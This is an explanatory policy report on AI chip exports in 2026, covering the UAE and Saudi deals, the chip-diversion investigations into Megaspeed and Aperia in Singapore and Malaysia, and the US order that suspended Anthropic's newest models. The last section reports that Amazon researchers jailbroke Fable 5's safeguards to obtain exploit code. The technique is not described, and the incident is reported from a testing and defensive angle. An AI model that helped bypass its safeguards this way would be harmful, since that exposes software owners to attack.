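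The Commerce Department justified the change partly by the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. This is an unusual reason to relax a rule meant to keep chips from China. The UAE may have become a more trustworthy ally, but its help against Iran gives little evidence of how well its data centres screen Chinese customers.

The exemption also takes away officials' chance to question each large sale. They can still withdraw a company's approved status, but that is a drastic step against a partner that hosts American troops. The requirement to match investment will be harder to enforce for the same reason.

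Critics also see a conflict of interest. The rule promises to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks. The payment does not prove that the rule was a favour, but it makes it harder for the administration to show that it acted on security grounds alone.

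### Humain in Saudi Arabia

Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). It is further from that goal than G42 is from completing its campus, but it already has chips in use. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that AMD processors were running for customers in Saudi Arabia by September 2026, and that Humain, AMD and Cisco plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027.

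Humain's next Nvidia order is for up to 84 megawatts of capacity, or about 27,000 processors, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). An unnamed American customer will use 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). So part of Humain's business, like G42's, will be renting computing capacity to American companies.

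The larger sites are at an early stage. Humain and the developer DataVolt have started building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)). In October Humain was still seeking a contractor for a 100-megawatt data centre in Riyadh, estimated to cost $1 billion (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026)).

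Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain signed loans worth up to $667 million with the state's National Infrastructure Fund in November. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), $293 million will buy processors for about 25 megawatts, and $373 million will pay for substations and power lines that could eventually serve a gigawatt. Saudi Arabia has abundant energy but still has to deliver it to the sites.

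### What exists in December 2026

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are late. In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, said they would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, but according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, builders finished the two buildings only in December. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before normal use. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* had promised that this capacity would go live in 2026, which now looks unlikely.

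| | Announced | Licensed | Delivered or built | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | Approved companies exempt from licences since July 2026 | Buildings for 200 MW | None; commissioning has begun |
| Microsoft in the UAE | $15.2 billion of spending from 2023 to 2029 | Equivalent of 81,900 A100s | At least 21,500 A100 equivalents by November 2025 | The same chips, serving Emirati customers |
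| Humain | More than 6 GW | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, authorised in November 2025 | First AMD systems; 100 MW under construction at Oxagon | First AMD systems |

G42's data-centre company, Khazna, is also preparing to hand over a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, north of Dubai, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026). Including Ajman, the UAE's new buildings could supply only 300 megawatts, and the region's importance to the AI industry still depends mostly on planned projects.

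### The war with Iran

After American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of what they said was the Stargate UAE construction site. Two people familiar with the project confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. The UAE's security relationship with the United States, which helped it obtain chips, has therefore also made their location more dangerous.

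Emirati officials are now revising the 5-gigawatt plan. The first phase will probably continue on the original site with extra protection, while the rest will be spread across the country. Officials are considering underground halls, missile and drone interceptors, electronic jamming and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the project's details.

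Spreading the campus over several sites would limit the damage from any one strike, but it would make training large models harder, because thousands of processors must exchange data constantly and this is easier within one site. Smaller sites would be better suited to answering users' requests. Inspectors would also have more places to check for missing chips and unauthorised customers.

Emirati companies kept building during the war after taking measures to protect workers, according to Al-Eqtisadiah, and Humain says its plans are on schedule. The war may have contributed to Stargate UAE's delay, though a project this large could easily have slipped by a few months in peacetime. Higher insurance and borrowing costs could matter more for the later phases, which depend on foreign companies choosing the Gulf over safer places.

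### The case for the deals

Sacks argued that Biden's restrictions "forced these countries into China's arms" and that Trump's policy shuts China out of the Middle East. Once a country has trained its engineers on Nvidia's software and built its data centres around American cloud services, moving to Huawei would be slow and expensive. The UAE also gave up its AI ties with China as part of the deal, which refusing to sell it chips would not have achieved.

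Huawei had little to offer, which weakens this argument. In mid-2025 it was offering Emirati customers a few thousand older Ascend 910B chips and remote access to better systems in China. Some of Trump's officials took this as evidence that the company had limited capacity to compete. Huawei's total output is still tiny beside Nvidia's, so it could not have equipped a 5-gigawatt campus soon. The United States was probably not at risk of losing the Gulf to Huawei before the 2030s.

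The Middle East Institute makes a stronger argument, based on the total compute each side can use. It describes competition with China as a "compute marathon" in which the United States needs partners abroad to expand its capacity. China's advantage in electricity supports this argument, since American companies benefit from running a gigawatt of data centres in Abu Dhabi if they could not get the same power at home. Gulf money also pays for much of the construction, and for more data centres in the United States.

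### The case against them

Critics worry first that China will benefit from the chips. At a large campus, theft is the least likely way for this to happen, since modern AI servers come in racks that weigh more than a tonne and inspectors can count them. A Chinese company could more easily rent computing through a front company registered elsewhere. Spies might also copy an American model's parameters from the machines that run it, giving China the trained model without the chips. Customer checks help prevent this kind of renting but do little against spying. Protection against spying depends mostly on the security standards that Washington has kept private.

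The second objection is that the United States is giving away compute. This is right if the industry is short of chips, because every processor in Abu Dhabi is one that an American data centre did not get. If the industry is short of power instead, the Gulf can run chips that would otherwise sit unused. Both were in short supply in 2026, so the deals probably took some chips from American data centres and put to use others that would have sat idle. American ownership reduces the loss but does not remove it, because a host government can cut off the electricity or seize the building.

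The Gulf governments are also authoritarian. The UAE bans political parties, and its national security adviser controls the company building Stargate UAE, though OpenAI describes the programme behind the site as "rooted in democratic values". In 2019 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered ToTok, a messaging app later linked to G42, to be an Emirati spying tool. Its makers denied this. More computing would make such surveillance cheaper and give the two governments leverage if a future American president objected to their conduct at home or in a regional war.

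The United States and the Gulf states each have leverage over the other. Washington has most influence before the chips arrive. Once installed, they will keep working, but they will fall behind newer models within a few years, and the Gulf states will need American approval again. In Chatham House's view, the UAE aligned itself with the United States from a position of strength, using its capital and energy to win better terms. The July 2026 exemption supports that view. But the UAE has given up its Chinese alternative in AI, and Chatham House warns that such an alignment is "a bet" on one superpower remaining willing and able to provide access.

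## Singapore and Malaysia: stopping the resale of chips to China

Washington set conditions for the UAE before most of the chips arrived, but companies in Southeast Asia had already bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers when investigators began to ask where some of them had gone. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, to the Entity List. Bloomberg describes Megaspeed as the region's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. No court has found that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and the company says its business is lawful.

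### How Chinese users get restricted computing

Many buyers of Nvidia's chips receive their invoices in Singapore but use the chips elsewhere, often in Malaysia. Nvidia attributed about 18% of its revenue to Singapore in the year to January 2025. Yet a Singaporean minister told parliament that products physically delivered there made up less than 1%, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Most of this gap probably reflects ordinary business, since multinational companies often buy through one office for use in another, but this practice makes dishonest purchases harder to spot.

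The simplest way to get chips to China is to resell the servers that contain them. A company in Singapore orders servers from an American manufacturer, states that it will use them itself, then ships them to Malaysia and on to China. This is illegal without a US licence, because American export law applies to the chips in every country, however many times they are resold.

Other buyers hide who owns them. Since November 2023 the United States has required a licence for advanced chips going to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is in Singapore or Malaysia. A Chinese group can conceal its control behind layers of holding companies in places such as the British Virgin Islands. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, only confirms the 2023 requirement, although the researcher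 Gerald Mako writes in Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* that it has closed this loophole. Some exporters had begun to doubt the requirement after Washington stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance also lets genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already have.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries instead of importing them. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers there, and the engineers used them to build an AI model. Renting was generally lawful under American rules, and Malaysian officials said only that they were checking whether anyone had broken a local law.

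The US rule of November 2026 on remote access covers large rentals of this kind. If each of the 300 servers held eight processors as powerful as the H200, the cluster would be about three times the size at which the rule requires a licence.

| Route | American law | Singaporean law | Malaysian law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reselling servers to China | Illegal without a licence | No enforcement of US-only controls, but lying to a supplier is an offence | Permit required since July 2025 |
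| Selling to a local company with a Chinese parent | Illegal without a licence since November 2023 | As above | No export permit needed if the chips stay in Malaysia |
| Renting chips remotely to a Chinese company | Generally lawful until November 2026; supplying chips for large rentals now requires a licence | No specific restriction | No specific restriction |

### The investigations into Megaspeed

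Megaspeed was formerly 7Road International, a gaming business with ties to Chinese state-backed investors. It changed its name in March 2023 and moved into cloud computing. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025 (cited in Liang 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, is a Singapore company with one listed director.

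Buying so much hardware was not illegal in itself. Before November 2026, companies in Singapore and Malaysia needed no American licence for advanced chips unless they had a Chinese parent or were buying for a forbidden user. The case depends on who ultimately controls Megaspeed and whether its servers stayed in Southeast Asia. If Megaspeed was not under Chinese control and only rented computing to Chinese customers, it may have broken no American export rule.

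Commerce Department officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but it has announced no charges against Megaspeed.

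Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025. Police suspected several companies, including Megaspeed, of making false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia and perhaps beyond. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that Singapore first learned of Washington's interest in the company at the June inspection. By then, the two governments had been investigating Megaspeed separately for four months.

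They have not worked together easily since then. Singapore has repeatedly asked American officials to help it get information from Super Micro, a US server maker, and says it has received little. Super Micro claims to have cooperated, according to *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's Cooperation Claims* (Prior, 2026).

In February 2026 the Singaporean police found too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information that played down her role at Megaspeed, and barred her from returning to Singapore. Company filings show that she left the board in November 2023, but the ministry describes her as chief executive and one of the company's key controllers at the time of the investigation. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. A supplier who checked only the register of directors would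 not have known she still had influence over the company.

The case drew worldwide attention in November 2026, when newspapers reported on Huang's ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), and on suspicions that she had spied for China. American intelligence agencies are still trying to find out whether she had a relationship with China's Ministry of State Security, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. Even if she did spy for China, that would not show that Megaspeed had diverted any chips.

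### The blacklisting and Megaspeed's defence

The November listing covers Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other companies. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. All seven now need a licence for any item covered by US export rules, including spare parts, and BIS will refuse applications by default.

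BIS could list the companies without proving that anyone had diverted chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will use all legal avenues to protect its reputation. The Financial Times had reported earlier in November that American officials had considered listing Megaspeed but delayed a decision. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing.

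Megaspeed says it cooperated with BIS's inspections and has hired an American law firm to count its processors and check its compliance with export controls (Cheong, 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). Nvidia told The New York Times in October 2025 that its own inquiry had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products. By then Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

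The inspections alone do not prove much. Neither government has published what the inspectors found in June 2025, and a check in Singapore could not account for servers in Malaysia. Inspectors can also be fooled. In another case, made public in 2026, American prosecutors alleged that smugglers had set out dummy servers for inspectors to count. A count of serial numbers at every site, by someone Megaspeed did not pay, would be better evidence.

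Malaysian officials are investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported imported hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed, Huang and six other people. None of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began, which may make a prosecution difficult even if the evidence is strong.

### The charges over 917 servers

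Singaporean prosecutors have charged other companies over Nvidia servers, but not Megaspeed. In their main case, the Aperia Group's chief executive, finance chief and head of sales face fraud charges. Prosecutors say that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Another defendant allegedly told Super Micro that the company Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out. Police have seized about S$1 million and barred the sale of a house worth around S$55 million.

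On 13 November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that bought 917 servers from Aperia. The purchases took place between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Police say Shi had reason to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors also charged the two companies, and the case now involves five people and six companies.

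If each server held eight processors, as is common, the 917 servers would contain about 7,300. Tom's Hardware calls them smuggled, but the charges concern a deception and its proceeds, not smuggling. A court could convict everyone involved without deciding whether any of the servers reached China. The investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia, and Singaporean officials have not said where they ended up.

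### How many chips get through

In May 2026 American authorities accused a Bangkok company of helping to divert Nvidia servers worth billions of dollars to Chinese companies, including Alibaba, according to Mako. The accusation also embarrassed the Thai government, because the company had ties to Thailand's national AI programme. It remains an allegation, but if it is correct, one intermediary handled hardware on a scale similar to all of Megaspeed's known imports. In that case, stopping a few large buyers might matter more than catching many small smugglers.

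Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that reach China. In the best-known estimate, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Washington think tank CNAS put the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. They extrapolated from public evidence about smuggling operations, and the range is wide because they had to assume so much about undetected ones. In July 2025, the Financial Times found that Chinese buyers had obtained at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors in three months, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. That figure excludes rented computing.

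Criminal cases provide another minimum estimate of chip smuggling. The Justice Department says 17 people in six investigations face charges over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips under the Trump administration. But the number of cases depends on how hard officials look, so a rise could reflect more smuggling or better enforcement.

These totals should exclude Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports because investigators have not established that any of them reached China, but this one case could change the totals considerably. At an assumed price of $40,000 for each processor and its share of the server, the imports would amount to about 115,000 processors over nearly three years. Megaspeed, the most prominent suspected case, could therefore have supplied China with anywhere from no chips to almost as many as CNAS's median estimate for all routes combined in 2024.

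### What Singapore and Malaysia enforce

Singapore has an extensive export control system for goods on internationally agreed lists, but it does not enforce controls that one country imposes alone. The Ministry of Home Affairs says it still expects companies to take other countries' rules into account and will not let them use fraud to get around those rules. Prosecutors have therefore relied on fraud law. Misleading a supplier about where its servers are going can be charged as fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

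Under fraud law, prosecutors need to prove that somebody lied, so they may have no case if the supplier knew where the servers were going or never asked. They may also need records from the manufacturer and from every country the servers passed through, which is why Super Micro's cooperation matters. Singapore charged three men within weeks of opening its investigation in 2025, but did not charge any companies until July 2026.

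Malaysia has gone further towards controlling the chips themselves. Early in 2025 its trade minister said Washington wanted it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. In July Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through the country. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. An exporter who ships such chips to China without a permit now breaks Malaysian law as well as American law.

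The permit does not cover chips that stay in Malaysian data centres for Chinese customers to use. On 24 November 2026 the trade ministry partly addressed this gap for the companies Washington had just blacklisted. It said Malaysia's investment agency would advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). The advice was not legally binding, but few operators are likely to ignore it because they need American chips themselves.

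Mako thinks the region's main weakness is a shortage of expertise, more than a lack of political will. Regulators often lack up-to-date information on who owns a company, and Chinese groups can reorganise their holdings faster than officials can trace them. Mako considers Singapore well equipped and Thailand more exposed, because Thailand's data centres have multiplied while doubts remain about its controls. In 2025 the United States had only one BIS export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

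Electricity records would make it difficult to pass off a warehouse of dummy servers as a working data centre. The 115,000 processors in the example above would draw roughly 170 megawatts if each used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, so a company claiming to run them in Malaysia would need power bills to match. The records would not reveal who was using the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would instead require chips to have features that help verify their location.

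### Why neither government wants to choose

Malaysia wants data centres from both American and Chinese companies. By the end of 2024, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had announced more than $10 billion of investment there, and ByteDance about $2 billion. Chinese customers also fill locally owned data centres, and if Malaysia turned them away, it would lose business to its neighbours. China is also the largest trading partner of both Malaysia and Singapore.

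Both governments have reason to object to enforcing American limits on AI chip sales. No international body agreed to these limits, and Washington has changed them repeatedly. In 2026 it approved hundreds of thousands of sales to China while pressing Malaysia and Singapore to prevent others. A small state that enforces one power's rules may also find it harder to refuse when another power asks for the same. China could, for example, ask Malaysia to block re-exports of Chinese rare earths to companies that China has blacklisted.

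Washington's case is also strong. Once a server has left the United States, only the host country's police and customs officers can readily find out where it is. If they do not look, American officials can either tolerate the resale or restrict exports. Singapore and Malaysia earn money as hubs for American technology, so it seems fair to expect them to help protect it. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has accepted part of this argument, saying that Singapore does not want companies to use it as "a conduit" around American controls.

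In October 2025, Malaysia went further on paper by signing a trade agreement that committed it to align with American export controls. The agreement lost much of its value to Malaysia four months later, after the US Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for the tariffs that the agreement was meant to limit. Malaysia's chip permit did not depend on the agreement and remains in place.

Both countries face American restrictions despite their cooperation. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to either country, but exempts American-owned companies. Microsoft can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor must wait for approval. The rule makes it easier to know who controls the chips, but much of the burden falls on honest local companies. Analysts also expect the Megaspeed case to leave Singapore less freedom in the chip trade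 and to slow business there, according to CNA's *Nvidia-Megaspeed saga could squeeze Singapore's room in chips space* (2026).

The UAE, by contrast, won an exemption from chip licences in July. Four months later, Singapore became subject to a new licence requirement, even though it has more experience than the UAE of enforcing export controls and has joined Pax Silica. One reason may be that the UAE concentrates its chips in a few large projects, run by companies that have negotiated terms with Washington. Singapore and Malaysia have many more buyers, and their governments do not control most of them. The UAE also offered investment in the United States and help in a war.

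Ryan Hass, a former White House official, warned in Fulcrum's *US-China AI Competition* in 2025 that too much American pressure could push Southeast Asian countries towards Chinese technology. Huawei makes too few chips for this to be an immediate danger in hardware, but Washington's leverage depends on that shortage. If Huawei can export in quantity by the end of the decade, a Malaysian company that has spent years waiting for American licences would have a good reason to buy from it.

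## The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from American AI models

Until June 2026, American export controls mostly covered the hardware behind AI, and people in allied countries could use the leading American models like any other online service. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the public one stayed off until 1 July.

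### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous for general release. It gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their own systems first. On 2 June it added about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare organisations, in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The countries included India, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*.

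On 9 June, Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and blocked requests that might help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Glasswing partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received the order in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

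On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 came back first for approved American organisations.

Unlike the order, the limits on OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 models were formally voluntary and did not depend on nationality. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI restricted the models to a small group of partners and told officials which partners were taking part. It said this should not become "the long-term default". The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the models to everyone on 9 July, after the government had approved the launch.

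### Is using a hosted model an export?

Fable 5 is a hosted model, which means it runs on servers its provider controls and customers send it requests over the internet. Restricting access to it works differently from restricting access to chips.

| | Shipping a chip | Using a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What the foreign customer receives | A physical processor | Answers; the model stays on the provider's servers |
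| What inspectors can check | Serial numbers and sites | Accounts, payments and internet addresses |
| What happens if Washington withdraws permission | Installed chips keep working | Access can end within hours |

The provider's servers were a very effective chokepoint, although R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. The difficulty was telling one user from another.

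Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain transactions and takes effect without public consultation. BIS has sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers behind the letter to Anthropic. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The US government had not previously used either power to require a licence for every foreigner.

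The order could reach foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, never its parameters or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore doubts that using the model counts as a release. The order also contradicted BIS's earlier advice that remote access was not an export.

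The department would probably reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software in machine-readable form, which the deemed-export rule does not cover even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, considers the government's legal framework at least plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. That theory would fit a model that can write working attack code, but the letter restricted the two models as a whole and did not identify a controlled item.

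Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, which made a ruling on the main question less likely. The November 2026 rule on remote access does not settle that question either, because it requires a licence to send chips to a data centre but not to let somebody use a model there.

### Why a nationality rule shut out Americans too

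Anthropic could have blocked particular countries fairly easily, since a user's internet address shows their rough location. It already bars use of its models in Greater China, which is why JPMorgan Chase cut off its Hong Kong staff's access, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

Nationality is much harder to check. A French engineer in Boston and her American colleague may use the same office network and company account. The order required Anthropic to block the engineer, unless she was a lawful permanent resident, but allowed it to keep serving her colleague. Many customers reach Claude through other software, such as coding tools and sales platforms. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that controls would have to cover these indirect connections too.

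Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that evening, and breaking export law can be a crime, so the only safe way to comply was to switch off both models for everyone. With several months' notice, it might have asked business customers to certify who was using the models.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. They had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass the model's safeguards, for Fable 5 and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

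Officials had good reason to take the jailbreak seriously. Only the safeguards separated the public product from a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that US officials feared foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to find weaknesses in software. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...". If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, a long technical review would have given attackers time to use it.

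Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company says officials gave it only verbal evidence. It argues that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling a model over a narrow one would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

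Anthropic's later tests supported its position. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it rejects harmless coding requests more often.

Anthropic had a stake in these results, and Amazon's report is not public. But more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also urged the government to lift the order, arguing that rival models had similar abilities. The evidence suggests that this jailbreak added little danger, but it does not rule out a worse one, which Anthropic expects somebody to find eventually. Even then, a ban on foreigners would be a poor remedy, because an American criminal could use the same technique.

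Some critics suspected a political motive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The request to OpenAI two weeks after the order suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, although OpenAI did not receive a binding order.

The order also seemed inconsistent with American chip policy. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy under Trump, mocked the administration for wanting to export advanced chips to China while banning Britain from the best American models.

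### What stopped working

The shutdown affected hundreds of millions of potential users, but Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so most customers could switch to a slightly less capable model. The shutdown was probably most disruptive for companies that had immediately moved their software to Fable 5.

Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* also reports that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost access to tools. Neither names a hospital or describes any harm to patients. Some hospitals may well have been testing the model, but few could have come to rely on it in three days.

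The order affected some cyber defenders more than others. It did not cover Mythos Preview, the older model in Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that two American members, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, confirmed they still had access to it. It is less clear how many foreign members did.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, seems to have lost a tool it had been offered rather than one it was already using, although it is often described as having been cut off. Anthropic offered it access shortly before the order, but the two sides still had to agree on security arrangements, and an ENISA source said that nothing was confirmed, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

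### How allied governments responded

The European Commission said on 14 June that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). It then opened talks with the White House. Anthropic wanted to restore access but could not do so without American permission.

Britain asked for an exemption for its citizens and companies. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and an administration official called exemptions even for G7 allies "completely illogical", according to a New York Post report reproduced in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). In the government's view, an exemption would have restored access to an unsafe model for tens of millions of people. It would also have been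 as hard for Anthropic to administer as the original rule.

In France, the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, reached a similar conclusion in *Dependence Day?* (2026), which calls for European computing power, public and private demand for European products, and efforts to attract foreign engineers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

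European researchers disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted large joint investments in European models, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Baroness Lloyd, a British minister, told the House of Lords that the UK should develop technologies "that no one else can do without", according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

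Europe already has such a technology in ASML's lithography machines, but neither the Commission nor the Dutch government appears to have used it as leverage. It would have been poor leverage anyway, because withholding a machine takes months to affect chip production and would have hurt TSMC and Samsung long before it restored anyone's access to Fable 5.

### What changed afterwards

In the clearest new access arrangement, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, for defensive purposes only and without access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The order explains only part of the three-month delay, because the two sides had been negotiating terms since May.

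Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, access to Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, the first time the company had left the institute out. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies, though Anthropic had not explained its decision. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra around the same time. Allies' access therefore depends on the choices of individual companies as well as on Washington.

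The order's withdrawal gave foreign customers no new protection. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and faster warnings of misuse. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. His letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives customers no right to notice or appeal.

Spencer Fane advises companies to include contract terms for sudden government bans, specifying who pays and how quickly a supplier must provide another model. The advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that many contracts have changed.

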